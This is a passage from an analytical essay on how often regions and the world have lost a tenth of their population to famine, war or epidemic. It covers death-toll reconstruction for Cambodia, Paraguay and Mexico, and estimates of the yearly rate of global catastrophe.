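| Timor-Leste, 1975–79 | 650,000 | 85,000–200,000 | 13–31% | 4 years | Yes |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 7.8 million | 0.5–1.07 million | 6–14% | 100 days | About a tenth |

In every twentieth-century case, a state or army controlled people's food, their movement or both. This helps explain how such large regions could lose so many people, since a government can impose the same grain quota or order the same killings in every district in a single season. State control can also limit the loss in some places, as in Ukraine, where towns received rations and lost far fewer people than the villages around them.

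In many of these cases, but not all, people were kept from fleeing. Soviet police turned back Ukrainian peasants, Chinese communes stopped their members from leaving, and Rwandan militias closed the roads. In Ireland, the obstacle was the price of a ticket abroad. Many Kazakhs, however, did escape.

The two older cases had no single organised perpetrator. Germany had no authority strong enough to protect its villages from a dozen competing armies. Ireland had a working government, which fed three million people a day in 1847 and then stopped. A state can contribute to a loss this large by seizing food, collapsing or withholding help.

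### Why large famines became rarer after 1961

Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about 70 million people in the twentieth century. Most of those deaths came before 1962, as did all five of the deadliest famines since 1870 listed by the World Peace Foundation. Since then, the main candidate for a country that lost a tenth of its population to famine is North Korea in the 1990s. Meng and colleagues mention a common belief that 2 to 3 million people died there, about 10% of the population. Later studies based on North Korean censuses estimate about 300,000 to 1 million deaths, or 1% to 5%.

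Better farming is one reason for the decline. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests from the 1960s, and roads and trucks made it easier to move food to places that ran short. Vaccines and clean water now prevent many of the infections that killed people in earlier famines, and oral rehydration is a cheap treatment for diarrhoea. Early warnings and international aid also help, if those in power let the aid through.

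Politics probably mattered more for the largest tolls. By Meng and colleagues' count, more than 60% of the century's famine deaths happened in economies without free markets, and a few decisions by the Soviet and Chinese governments account for many of them. China began importing grain in 1961 and took control of farming away from the large communes the next year. Sen has argued that democracies with a free press don't have major famines, because governments that ignore hunger lose elections. If the decline in famine deaths depends this much on how governments behave, a government that controlled the food supply could still reverse it in its own country.

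The worst recent famines have happened where armies blocked food. In Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, the government and its allies cut off most supplies during the war of 2020–22. Estimates of the death toll range from under 200,000 to 600,000, or roughly 3% to 10% of about 6 million people, though the highest figure includes soldiers from outside the region. Tigray may have come close to losing a tenth of its population, but nobody has been able to count the dead properly.

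Sudan's army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023. The IPC's experts confirmed famine in the Zamzam displacement camp in 2024 and in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in 2025. The Rapid Support Forces besieged El Fasher for about 18 months and built an earth wall around it, which trapped civilians and kept food out. The highest widely quoted death toll for the war up to late 2025, about 400,000, is under 1% of Sudan's roughly 50 million people. Millions of people escaped the fighting, and the famine was concentrated in particular camps and cities.

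The IPC also confirmed famine in and around Gaza City in August 2025, after Israel had stopped all food from entering Gaza for about 11 weeks that spring and restricted supplies afterwards. Almost nobody could leave. Even so, by that October the health ministry had recorded only several hundred deaths from malnutrition, not counting people whose illnesses became fatal because they were hungry. Violence had killed about 5% of Gaza's people by then. More food came in after the October ceasefire, and by December the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine.

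Some researchers think the IPC's death-rate threshold is reached too late in famines like Gaza's. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* describes an article in *The Lancet* by the epidemiologist L. H. Lumey and others, who argue that the threshold suits rural Africa better than middle-income cities. In a rural population that normally loses 15 people per 1,000 a year, the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 a day is about five times the usual rate. Gaza's young population normally loses only three or four per 1,000 a year, so the same threshold is about 20 times its usual rate.

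## How uncertain are the tolls, and do the doubts change the count?

Many historical death tolls are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but often the whole plausible range is either above or below a tenth of the population. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge probably lost between 13% and 30% of its people, so historians can disagree by more than a million deaths and still agree that it passed the threshold. Accounting for uncertainty in a set of ten losses, most of them disputed, lowers the expected number that passed from seven to about six and a half. A bias shared by all the estimates would change the count more.

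### How researchers reconstruct a toll

If a region held one census before a disaster and another after it, researchers can rearrange the balancing equation so that the excess deaths $E$ are whatever is left over:

$$E = P_{\text{start}} - P_{\text{end}} + B - D_{\text{normal}} + M$$

Here $D_{\text{normal}}$ is the number of deaths that would have happened anyway. Any error in the other terms changes the toll by the same number of people, but by a much larger percentage. Suppose a famine killed 1 million people in a region of 8 million. If a historian overestimates the starting population by 5%, the estimated toll rises by 400,000, or 40%.

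The starting population is often the least certain figure, because it may have to be projected from a census that is many years old. Paraguay went to war in 1864, and its last usable census dated from 1846. Whigham and Potthast (1999), in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, estimate that the country had 284,000 to 293,000 people in 1846 and 389,000 to 457,000 in 1864. The 1864 range is much wider because they allow for growth of 1.75% to 2.5% a year.

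Mistakes about births and migration can also inflate a toll. A historian who assumes a normal number of births during a famine will count children who were never born among the dead, and one who misses a wave of refugees will count those refugees as dead too.

Death registers avoid most of these problems, but they tend to break down when deaths are highest, and researchers still have to decide how many of the deaths would have happened anyway. In Gaza, damaged infrastructure and political motives probably both affect the official count, according to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025).

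Researchers can also ask survivors which of their relatives died. This misses families with no survivors, and it may count a death several times if surviving siblings all report the same dead brother. Scaling up the answers requires a total population, so an error in the starting population still affects the toll. An unusual sample can also distort the estimate. Adhikari, Islam and Jalal (2025), in *Death toll among the Bangladeshi refugees of the 1971 war*, extrapolate from deaths reported in several camps to 9.9 million refugees. If journalists mostly visited the worst camps, the result will be too high.

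For older or poorly documented disasters, the only evidence may be graves and abandoned houses. Graves rarely show how many other people lie undiscovered elsewhere. To estimate a population from houses, researchers have to guess how many were occupied at the same time and how many people lived in each.

### Cambodia, 1975–79

Researchers have tried nearly all of these methods in Cambodia. *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline 2015) reviews nine estimates of excess deaths under the Khmer Rouge, which range from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge produced the highest by adding up testimonies from across the country without removing duplicates. The historian Michael Vickery produced the lowest by combining a low population estimate for 1975 (7.64 million) with a high one for 1981 (6.8 million), which left few missing people to account for. Even so, his toll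 is 9.7% of his starting population.

Marek Sliwinski collected about 1,260 testimonies and estimated 1.84 to 1.87 million deaths in Cambodia. The two figures reflect only two different assumptions, so the narrow range doesn't show that the estimate is precise. A survey of mass graves had found 20,442 pits by 2004, with a tally of about 1.1 million bodies. Forensic teams could examine only a small fraction of the bodies, so it is unclear how many of these people were killed and how many died of starvation or illness.

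Heuveline tried to measure the uncertainty. He projected the population forward from the 1962 census to April 1975, when the Khmer Rouge took power, and backward from the 1998 census to January 1979, when they fell. The calculation needed 47 uncertain inputs, such as how many people each census missed and how many refugees left. He gave each input a probability distribution and drew values at random to produce 100 versions of the 1975 population and 100 of the 1979 population. Pairing each 1975 version with each 1979 version gave him 10,000 possible histories.

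The median history has 1.9 million excess deaths, and 95% of the histories have between 1.2 and 2.76 million. As a share of everyone at risk, including children born during those years, the median is 21% and the 95% interval is 13.4% to 29.8%. Only about one history in 200 has fewer than a million deaths. Heuveline admits that choosing the distributions was partly subjective, but he deliberately made them wide. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) reports that the experts who advised the Khmer Rouge tribunal reached a similar estimate of 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths in a population of 7.84 to 8.1 million.

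In millions, the subtraction looks roughly like this:

$$8.1 - 6.4 + 0.9 - 0.4 - 0.3 = 1.9$$

The 0.9 million births, 0.4 million normal deaths and 0.3 million emigrants are round figures that fit Heuveline's results.

These figures also change the count of net declines since 1950. Cambodia missed that list because the US Census Bureau estimates that its population fell by only 8% from 1975 to 1980. But a fall from 8.1 to 6.4 million is 21%, and even Heuveline's lowest plausible figure for 1975 and his highest for 1979 give a fall of 13%. The first official estimate for 1980 was also 6.4 million. Cambodia therefore probably belongs on the list, which would bring the number of larger places to thirteen. It would also be one of the very few where deaths caused most of the fall.

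### Paraguay, 1864–70

Estimates of Paraguay's losses in its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay run from 9% to 69% of the population. The low figure comes from the historian Vera Blinn Reber, who argued in 1988 that the country lost between 8.7% and 18.5% of its people. Most earlier accounts had put the loss at half.

Then an army major came across an 1870 census in the archive of Paraguay's defence ministry. Whigham and Potthast used other sources for the capital and one other town, which brought the count to 116,351, and added 25,000 to 50,000 people for places with no returns. They put the pre-war population at 420,000 to 450,000, so the loss was 60% to 69%.

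Reber (2002), in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, objects that the census has complete figures for only 30 of the country's 95 districts, and that refugees may have fled to the missing ones. Whigham and Potthast (2002) seem to answer this well in *Refining the Numbers*, where they point out that some of those districts were temporary camps or ranches, and that most Paraguayans lived in the central area, which the census covers well.

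Reber's other objection, that the population would have had to recover implausibly fast, is harder to dismiss. Paraguay's statistics office put the population at 329,645 in its revised figures for 1886. To reach that from 166,351, the top of Whigham and Potthast's range, the population would have had to grow by 4.4% a year for 16 years. The highest rate Reber found anywhere in the nineteenth-century Americas was about 2.7%, according to *Revisão e algumas contribuições ao debate da demografia paraguaia*, a Brazilian review of the debate.

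Whigham and Potthast suspect that the office inflated its figures because Paraguay wanted foreign investors to think it had plenty of workers. The original count for 1886 was only 239,774. Reaching that from 166,351 in 1870 would take growth of 2.3% a year, which is possible. But the 1899 census found 490,719 people, which would take growth of 3.8% a year for 29 years. Unless that census was badly inflated too, more people survived the war than Whigham and Potthast think.

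A middle estimate comes from the geographer Jan Kleinpenning, who prefers a reported census of January 1873 that gave a population of 221,079 (*Strong Reservations about "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, 2002). That implies a loss of 43% to 52% from Whigham and Potthast's pre-war range of 389,000 to 457,000, or 24% to 31% from Reber's lower pre-war figures. But the 1873 census may never have taken place. The figures reached Europe through a German consul, a traveller at the time doubted them, and Whigham and Potthast found no mention of such a census in Paraguayan newspapers.

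The ratio of women to men gives a check that doesn't depend on the total. Where the 1870 returns give age and sex, they list 50,997 women and 14,266 men above the age of about twelve. Before the war there were around 90 men for every 100 women, so there should have been about 45,900 men. The 31,600 missing men are 23% of the population that would otherwise have been there. The disputed 1873 figures also give 23%.

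This calculation assumes that no women or children died, so the real loss was probably larger. Deaths could have stayed below a tenth only if more than half of the missing men were alive elsewhere. Whigham and Potthast think several thousand people may have been prisoners abroad, which is far too few. Paraguay almost certainly passed the threshold, though nobody can say whether it lost a quarter of its people or two-thirds.

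The five-year limit makes little difference. *The Paraguayan War (1864–70)* dates the war from December 1864 to March 1870, which is five years and three months. If the deaths were spread evenly, 95% of them occurred within five years.

### Mexico and the Americas after 1492

Hardly anyone disputes that the Native American population fell to a small fraction of its former size within a century of European conquest. But Whitmore (1991) observes in *Sixteenth-Century Population Collapse in the Basin of Mexico* that researchers disagree about nearly everything else, including the size of the original population.

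The historians Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated the population of central Mexico at 25.2 million. *Indian Population Patterns in Colonial Spanish America* contrasts this with Ángel Rosenblat's estimate of 4.5 million for the whole of Mexico. A computer simulation described in *Rebecca Storey discusses the population of Mesoamerica* gives 16 million.

Cook and Borah relied heavily on records of tribute, the tax that Native communities paid. In *Epidemics, Population and Tribute in New Spain in the 16th Century*, Calderón Fernández and Sánchez Santiró (2023) ask whether Cook and Borah's totals are still acceptable, since tribute also changed for reasons unrelated to population. In *Numbers from Nowhere*, Henige (1998) concludes that nobody can put a meaningful number on the population at contact.

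A century-long collapse might seem too slow to count, but a large enough one has to contain a qualifying window. A population that loses a tenth every five years for a century ends up with

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

of its original size. If it falls by more than 88%, at least one of the 20 windows must therefore include a fall of more than a tenth. Cook and Borah thought that only about 3% of central Mexico's Native population remained after a century, which is an average fall of 16% every five years.

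This argument no longer works if the starting population was much smaller. If Mexico started with 4.5 million people and fell to the same low point of about 750,000 (3% of 25.2 million), its population fell by an average of 8.5% every five years. Whether the loss passed a tenth in any five-year window then depends on how unevenly the deaths were spread.

The losses in 16th-century Mexico were very uneven, because a few epidemics caused many of the deaths. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that an epidemic known as cocoliztli killed 5 to 15 million people in 1545–48, or up to 80% of the Native population. Another in 1576–78 killed 2 to 2.5 million, about half of those who remained.

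These tolls assume a high starting population. Even the lower toll for 1545–48 is larger than Rosenblat's count of Mexico's entire population. The percentages are more reliable. If a historian assumes five people per taxpayer when there were really four, a fall from 1,000 taxpayers to 500 is still a fall of half. The percentage is wrong only if the error changes over time, for example because officials began to tax people who had been exempt. A change in the tax rules would have to be enormous to make a loss of less than a tenth look like a loss of half.

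The death toll of the 1520 smallpox epidemic is less clear. Acuna-Soto and colleagues say it killed 5 to 8 million people, but the historian Francis Brooks called it a mild attack with "some deaths, and little further effect". McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995) disputes Brooks's account.

The choice of region matters too. Both cocoliztli epidemics largely spared the hot coastal lowlands, but the lowlands lost a larger share of their people overall than the central plateau did. Most of the coastal deaths must have had other causes and may have come at other times.

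### The chance that each event passed a tenth

A simple model shows how much these doubts affect a count. Treat each event's range of estimates, from $L$ to $H$, as a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true share was lower and a 5% chance that it was higher. Assume that the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for errors that multiply, so that being twice too high is as likely as being twice too low. Let $f$ be the fraction of the loss that fell within the worst five years. The chance that the five-year loss was at least a tenth is then

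$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\left(f\sqrt{LH}/0.10\right)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(H/L)}{3.29},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For Ukraine the range is 9% to 17%, so the middle value is 12.4%, $\sigma$ is 0.193 and

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 1.24}{0.193}\right) \approx \Phi(1.10) \approx 0.86.$$

| Event | Range for the share lost | Fraction within five years | Chance of at least a tenth |
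|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1545–48 | 15–80% | 1 | 99% |
| Mexico, 1576–78 | 15–50% | 1 | over 99% |
| Ireland, 1846–51 | 8–18% | 0.95 | 70% |
| Paraguay, 1864–70 | 8.7–69% | 0.95 | 91% |
| Ukraine, 1932–34 | 9–17% | 1 | 86% |
| Anhui, 1958–62 | 6–21% | 1 | 62% |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 14.7–27.6% | 1 | over 99% |
| North Korea, 1990s | 1–10% | 1 | 5% |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 6–14% | 1 | 37% |
| Tigray, 2020–22 | 3–10% | 1 | 5% |

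The low ends for Mexico are guesses, and Paraguay's range is for net population loss, not deaths alone. Cambodia's range is Heuveline's 90% interval. The other ranges run from the lowest existing estimate to the highest, which is crude because bad estimates count as much as good ones. Correcting Anhui's low end for deaths missing from the registers raises it to about 9.5%, and raises the chance that Anhui lost a tenth of its population from 62% to 92%. Rwanda's chance rises from 37% to about 54% if the toll also includes the roughly 80,000 people who died in the refugee camps or were killed by the rebel army.

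The chances in the table add up to 6.6 events. Going by the middle of each range, seven of the ten passed a tenth. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that the true count is between five and eight. About four-fifths of the variance in the count comes from Ireland, Ukraine, Anhui and Rwanda, whose ranges all include a tenth. Of the cases that probably passed, Paraguay has by far the widest range, but it adds little variance because most of that range is well above a tenth.

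Errors may not be independent, though, since historians use similar methods and read one another's work. The expected number drops to 5.4 if every estimate in the table is 20% too high, and rises to 7.5 if the true shares are all 20% higher than the estimates. A bias shared by all the estimates therefore matters more to the count than an error in any one of them.

### Why lists of disasters are biased

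Estimated tolls are probably biased upward. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) points out that when a number has a plausible minimum but no maximum, people with big imaginations pull the average up. Later headcounts give a rough minimum for the population of the Americas before contact, but nothing comparable gives a maximum.

Using a tenth as the cut-off adds an upward bias to the count, even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Smaller disasters are more common than larger ones, so more losses lie just below a tenth than just above it. Suppose that 20 regions really lost 8% of their people and 10 really lost 12%, and that a quarter of the estimates in each group fall on the wrong side of a tenth. Then 5 regions are wrongly included and 2.5 are wrongly left out, so the list has 12.5 entries instead of 10.

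Papers also tend to repeat large round numbers without the doubts about them. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives 25 million people in Mexico before the conquest and 5 to 8 million deaths from smallpox, without mentioning any disagreement. Repetition can also change what a figure measures. Whigham and Potthast estimate that Paraguay lost 60% to 69% of its whole population, whereas Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues (2022), in *Country of Women*, write that the war killed "up to 70%" of the country's males.

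Lists of epidemics can also obscure when people died and how quickly. *The Role of Indigenous Epidemic Folk Stories in Shaping Adaptive Disease-Related Behaviors* lists the plague of 541–750, which killed 25% to 50% of the Roman Empire, alongside epidemics that lasted a few years. Spread evenly over those two centuries, a loss of half is less than 2% every five years. Such lists also favour well-documented events, which biases the count downward. For example, they won't include an island that lost a third of its people before anyone there kept records.

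Governments have reasons to overstate or understate death tolls. Cambodia's post-1979 government had an interest in making its predecessor look as murderous as possible, and many scholars dismiss its toll of 3.3 million as propaganda. A government that shares the blame for the deaths has reason to understate them. After Cyclone Nargis killed around 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, the military rulers kept aid workers out of the worst-hit area. PreventionWeb's *Science and politics of disaster death tolls* suggests that the rulers didn't want an accurate count because they had failed to pass on clear warnings.

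Officials can also distort a toll without meaning to, by exaggerating how many people are left. Some observers suspected that local officials in Cambodia had padded their headcounts in 1980 to get more aid. Because the toll is calculated by subtracting the number of survivors, each invented survivor lowers it by one.

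## Has the whole world ever lost a tenth, and what yearly rate follows?

The Black Death of 1346–53 is the only recorded event that probably killed a tenth of humanity within five years, though this depends on disputed estimates of the death toll. The writer Scott Alexander has doubted that any recorded event qualifies. The record suggests a yearly rate of very roughly 0.1%, or one event in a thousand years, but with so few cases, a rate ten times lower or three times higher would also fit.

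### The largest events

Jacob Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* gives death tolls and world populations for many kinds of disasters. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives low and high estimates for wars, and *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) gives them for the 1918 influenza. The figures in the table come from these sources, except the low end for the Black Death, which the next part explains.

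| Event | World population | Deaths | Share of humanity | Duration | A tenth in five years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 220–280 | 202 million | 36–40 million | 18–20% | 60 years | No |
| Plague of Justinian, 541–549 | 261 million | about 39 million | 15% | 8 years | Doubtful |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 240 million | 8–36 million | 3–15% | 8 years | Probably not |
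| Mongol conquests, 1206–1405 | 445 million | 41 million | 9% | two centuries | No |
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 450 million | 30–122 million | 7–27% | 7 years | Probably |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 1.86 billion | 20–100 million | 1–5% | about 2 years | No |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 2.3 billion | 48–85 million | 2–4% | 6 years | No |

The world clearly did not lose a tenth of its population in either the 1918 influenza or the Second World War. The influenza would have had to kill 186 million people, nearly twice the highest estimate, and the war about 230 million, nearly three times the highest estimate.

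The Three Kingdoms wars may have killed a fifth of humanity, but over 60 years that averages less than 2% every five years. The Mongol conquests killed less than a tenth of the world's population even in total. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, historians also use the name "Mongol conquests" for many separate campaigns, so it isn't obvious that they were one event.

The highest death toll estimate for the An Lushan rebellion comes from the drop in population between Chinese tax censuses taken before and after it. Some of the missing people may have been alive in places where taxes were no longer collected. Cirillo and Taleb think even the usual estimate of 13 million deaths could be ten times too high.

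It is harder to tell whether the Plague of Justinian killed a tenth of the world's population within five years. A loss of 15% spread evenly over eight years comes to only 9% in five, but the first wave may have killed most of the victims. The toll of 39 million is also doubtful. It equals the geometric mean of 15 million and 100 million, and some historians argue that the plague killed far fewer than 15 million people.

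The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago may have killed much more than a tenth of humanity. Steinhardt mentions a 97% fall in population. But archaeologists have found sites where people lived through the eruption with little sign of disruption, so Toba is a poor basis for a yearly rate.

### Did the Black Death kill a tenth of humanity?

The five-year limit matters little for the Black Death. Plague was in the Crimea by 1346 and finished crossing Russia in 1353, but nearly all the deaths in Europe and the Middle East came between late 1347 and late 1352. It is harder to establish whether the plague killed a tenth of the world's population, which was about 45 million people.

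Nineteenth-century historians thought the plague had killed at least a quarter of Europe's people. Since the mid-twentieth century, detailed local studies have found death rates of half or more in parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands. Many historians applied those death rates to the whole continent, which gives about 50 million deaths. If that is right, deaths in Europe alone amounted to more than a tenth of the world's population.

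Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, used pollen to test whether every region could have lost half its people. Medieval grain farming needed a lot of labour, so a loss that large should have left many fields to weeds and trees. The team compared cereal, pasture and tree pollen from before and after 1350, using 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 21 regions. As a check, they compared the pollen from Sweden and Poland with papal tax payments, and the two agreed.

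Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, south-western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but it held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia. It is therefore very unlikely that every region lost half its population. Many of the written records behind the high estimates come from towns, while at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside.

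However, pollen records can't show how many people died, and steady farming doesn't rule out the loss of a tenth of the population. The records average one sample every 58 years, so, like radiocarbon dates, they can miss a sudden loss followed by recovery within a few decades. Izdebski and colleagues also had too little pollen data to include the Low Countries or central and northern England.

A rough calculation shows how much of Europe had to die. Suppose Europe had 80 million people, and the Middle East and North Africa had 30 million, of whom a third died. Those 10 million deaths leave 35 million for Europe:

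$$\frac{0.10 \times 450 - 10}{80} \approx 44\%$$

Cirillo and Taleb use a smaller world population, 392 million in the late thirteenth century, which lowers the required European loss to 37%. Estimates of the actual loss run from about 25% to 60%, so if the Black Death killed nobody farther east, it may or may not have killed a tenth of the world. The low end in the table, 30 million, assumes a European loss of 25%.

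Steinhardt's toll of 122 million appears to be another geometric mean, of 75 million and 200 million. It requires tens of millions of deaths in Asia, for which the evidence is weak. Izdebski and colleagues note that a few well-documented European cases have shaped estimates for parts of Asia and Africa. The historian George Sussman found no evidence of a serious epidemic in fourteenth-century India, and nothing in Chinese sources that clearly identifies plague. China lost a great many people in that century, but it also had wars, floods and famines, and its epidemics were spread over decades.

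Still, reaching the threshold doesn't require many deaths in Asia. If 10 million people died there in the right five years, a European loss of 31% would be enough. The Black Death therefore probably passed the threshold, though by much less than Steinhardt's 27% suggests.

### How Steinhardt gets 0.2% a year

One or two cases are too few to give a reliable frequency. Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, instead used smaller disasters to estimate how often larger ones happen. He did this in a draft that became the 2023 essay *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*.

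He started with Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He left out genocides because most were already counted in war tolls, and technological disasters because they were much smaller. He divided each toll by the world population when the event began. Eighty-five events each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters.

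Next he kept only events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. That left 17. The essay counts five wars and four epidemics among them, but the draft's table has four wars and five epidemics, along with eight famines. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, when records are better:

$$\frac{11}{523 \text{ years}} \approx 0.02 \text{ a year}$$

To get from 1% to 10%, Steinhardt looked at how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier. Among those that killed at least 1%, he found that the frequency was roughly proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the share killed. An event that kills ten times as many people is then ten times rarer:

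$$0.02 \times \frac{1\%}{10\%} = 0.002 \text{ a year}$$

Over 25 years, the chance of at least one such event is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{25} \approx 5\%.$$

This is a base rate from past disasters, before Steinhardt adds anything for AI. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it implies about a 14% chance. That lies between the median superforecaster's 9% and the median expert's 20% in the forecasting tournament, although those forecasters were also considering unprecedented dangers.

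### How well does the estimate hold up?

The ten-year limit matters because the four deadliest of the 17 events all lasted more than five years. If their deaths were spread evenly, the Black Death would still have killed more than a tenth of the world's population in five years, using Steinhardt's toll, but the Plague of Justinian would have killed 9%. That would leave one event above a tenth instead of two.

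Errors in individual tolls have little effect on the rate at 1%. For example, the Chinese famine of 1959–61 isn't among the 17 cases. Using Yang Jisheng's toll of 36 million, or 1.2% of humanity, would add it and raise the number since 1500 from 11 to 12. At 10%, there are so few cases that one wrong toll can remove half or all of them.

The $1/r$ rule is the weakest step. Suppose the frequency is instead proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, so that a larger $\alpha$ makes big events rarer. The standard estimate of $\alpha$ from $n$ events above 1% is

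$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(r_i / 1\%)}.$$

For all 17 events this gives about 1.4, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.0. Steinhardt's value of 1 is inside that interval, but using 1.4 would cut his rate by more than half, to 0.09% a year. The 11 events since 1500 give about 2.7, which would lower the rate to 0.005% a year, or one event in more than 20,000 years.

These results differ so much because the deadliest event since 1500, the Second World War, killed only 3.1% of humanity by Steinhardt's figures. If the $1/r$ rule held, nearly a third of events above 1% should have been deadlier than that. The chance that none of the 11 was is

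$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{3.1}\right)^{11} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The conflict is milder if the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, the highest estimate. The deadliest event then killed 5.4% of the world's population, and the chance that none of the 11 events killed a larger share is about 10%.

In effect, Steinhardt combined the frequency of modern disasters with a curve that depends heavily on two ancient plagues. Reporting bias could make that curve too flat. Medieval writers were more likely to record the Black Death than a famine that killed 1% of humanity, so the early part of the list probably has too few of the smaller events. But leaving out the early centuries would discard the only event that probably passed the threshold.

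In *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time* (2023), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one commenter also criticized the dependence on old plagues, calling it "a little silly" to get a 5% chance from essentially two epidemics. The commenter argued that the Black Death could not happen again in the same way. That is probably true of plague, which antibiotics can treat, but a new disease might have no treatment.

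The $1/r$ rule also fails for smaller disasters. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counts only 0.08. He suggests that many smaller events went unrecorded, or that the true curve bends. If it bends, it may keep getting steeper above 1%, which would make a loss of a tenth rarer than he estimates.

### Estimates from wars and epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. War tolls have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large wars are rare but account for much of the total killing. An average of past wars can therefore be far too low, because the largest possible wars haven't happened yet. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people at today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, while their model gives an average of 36.9 million.

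The curve that fits their data on past wars implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the scale of deaths so that the whole world population corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve to the stretched data, and converted the results back. Removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random hardly ever changed the basic result.

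They don't give a rate for a loss of a tenth, but their figures imply one. Wars that would kill at least 50 million people today started about 104 years apart on average. A tenth of the 2015 population was 720 million people. In their model, the frequency of large wars falls roughly as $1/r^{0.63}$, so

$$\frac{1}{104} \times \left(\frac{720}{50}\right)^{-0.63} \approx 0.0018 \text{ a year}.$$

This is close to Steinhardt's rate, but it has no time limit, so all the deaths in wars that lasted for generations count. At 0.18% a year, about 3.6 such wars should have happened since the year 1. The table suggests that none of them killed a tenth of humanity within five years. If wars that fast also had a rate of 0.18% a year, the chance of seeing none would be only 3%, so their rate is probably lower.

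Marani and colleagues studied 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. Their records start after the Black Death, so unlike Steinhardt's, their estimate doesn't depend on ancient plagues. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world population. The 1918 influenza was the most intense, at 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

They put the current chance of an epidemic at least that intense at 0.25% a year. Around 1918 it was 1.1%, because new epidemics were starting more often. To kill a tenth of humanity in five years, an epidemic would need an intensity of 20 per 1,000 and would have to keep it up for the whole five years. In their model the frequency falls as intensity to the power of 0.71:

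$$0.0025 \times \left(\frac{20}{5.7}\right)^{-0.71} \approx 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

A shorter epidemic has to be more intense, so the rate falls to about 0.05% a year if the epidemic lasts two years and about 0.03% if it lasts one.

Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, so their curve describes diseases that mostly ran their course. It may therefore overstate the danger to a world with modern medicine. But they also warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases reach people from animals, which would roughly triple the chance of an extreme epidemic.

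The calculation also extrapolates well beyond the data, since 20 per 1,000 is 3.5 times the highest intensity on record. In an earlier conference abstract with the same title, Marani and colleagues extrapolated much further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should happen at least once every 12,000 years, which no observation since 1600 can test.

| Basis | Yearly rate of losing a tenth | Chance over 25 years |
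|---|---|---|
| One event in 2,000 years | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| Steinhardt's $1/r$ rule | 0.2% | 5% |
| Steinhardt's 17 events, with a fitted curve | 0.09% | 2.2% |
| His 11 events since 1500, with a fitted curve | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, wars of any length | 0.18% | 4.4% |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics lasting one to five years | 0.03–0.1% | 0.8–2.5% |

Most of these yearly rates are within about a factor of three of 0.1%. Their agreement offers only limited reassurance, because every rate except the first is extrapolated from smaller disasters. The first is a direct count, but it is extremely uncertain. By a standard Poisson calculation, one event in 2,000 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.28%.

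### Has the rate fallen since 1960?

Disasters that kill at least 0.1% of humanity have become rarer. Steinhardt counts nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. If each of the 19 had been equally likely to fall in either half, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.4%. The true chance is higher, since wars and famines often occur together, but the decline is probably real.

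For larger disasters, the lack of events since 1945 could easily be luck. None of Steinhardt's 17 events happened after 1945, and at his rate of 0.021 a year, a gap of 80 years has a probability of about 19%.

Cirillo and Taleb make the same argument about war. Wars that killed at least 5 million people started 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one is weak evidence of lasting peace. They found no trend in the frequency of large wars since 1500, and Taleb repeats in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that the risk of violent conflict has not been falling. However, nuclear deterrence or trade could have reduced the risk since 1945 without the change being detectable in their data yet.

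### Why regional rates don't convert into a world rate

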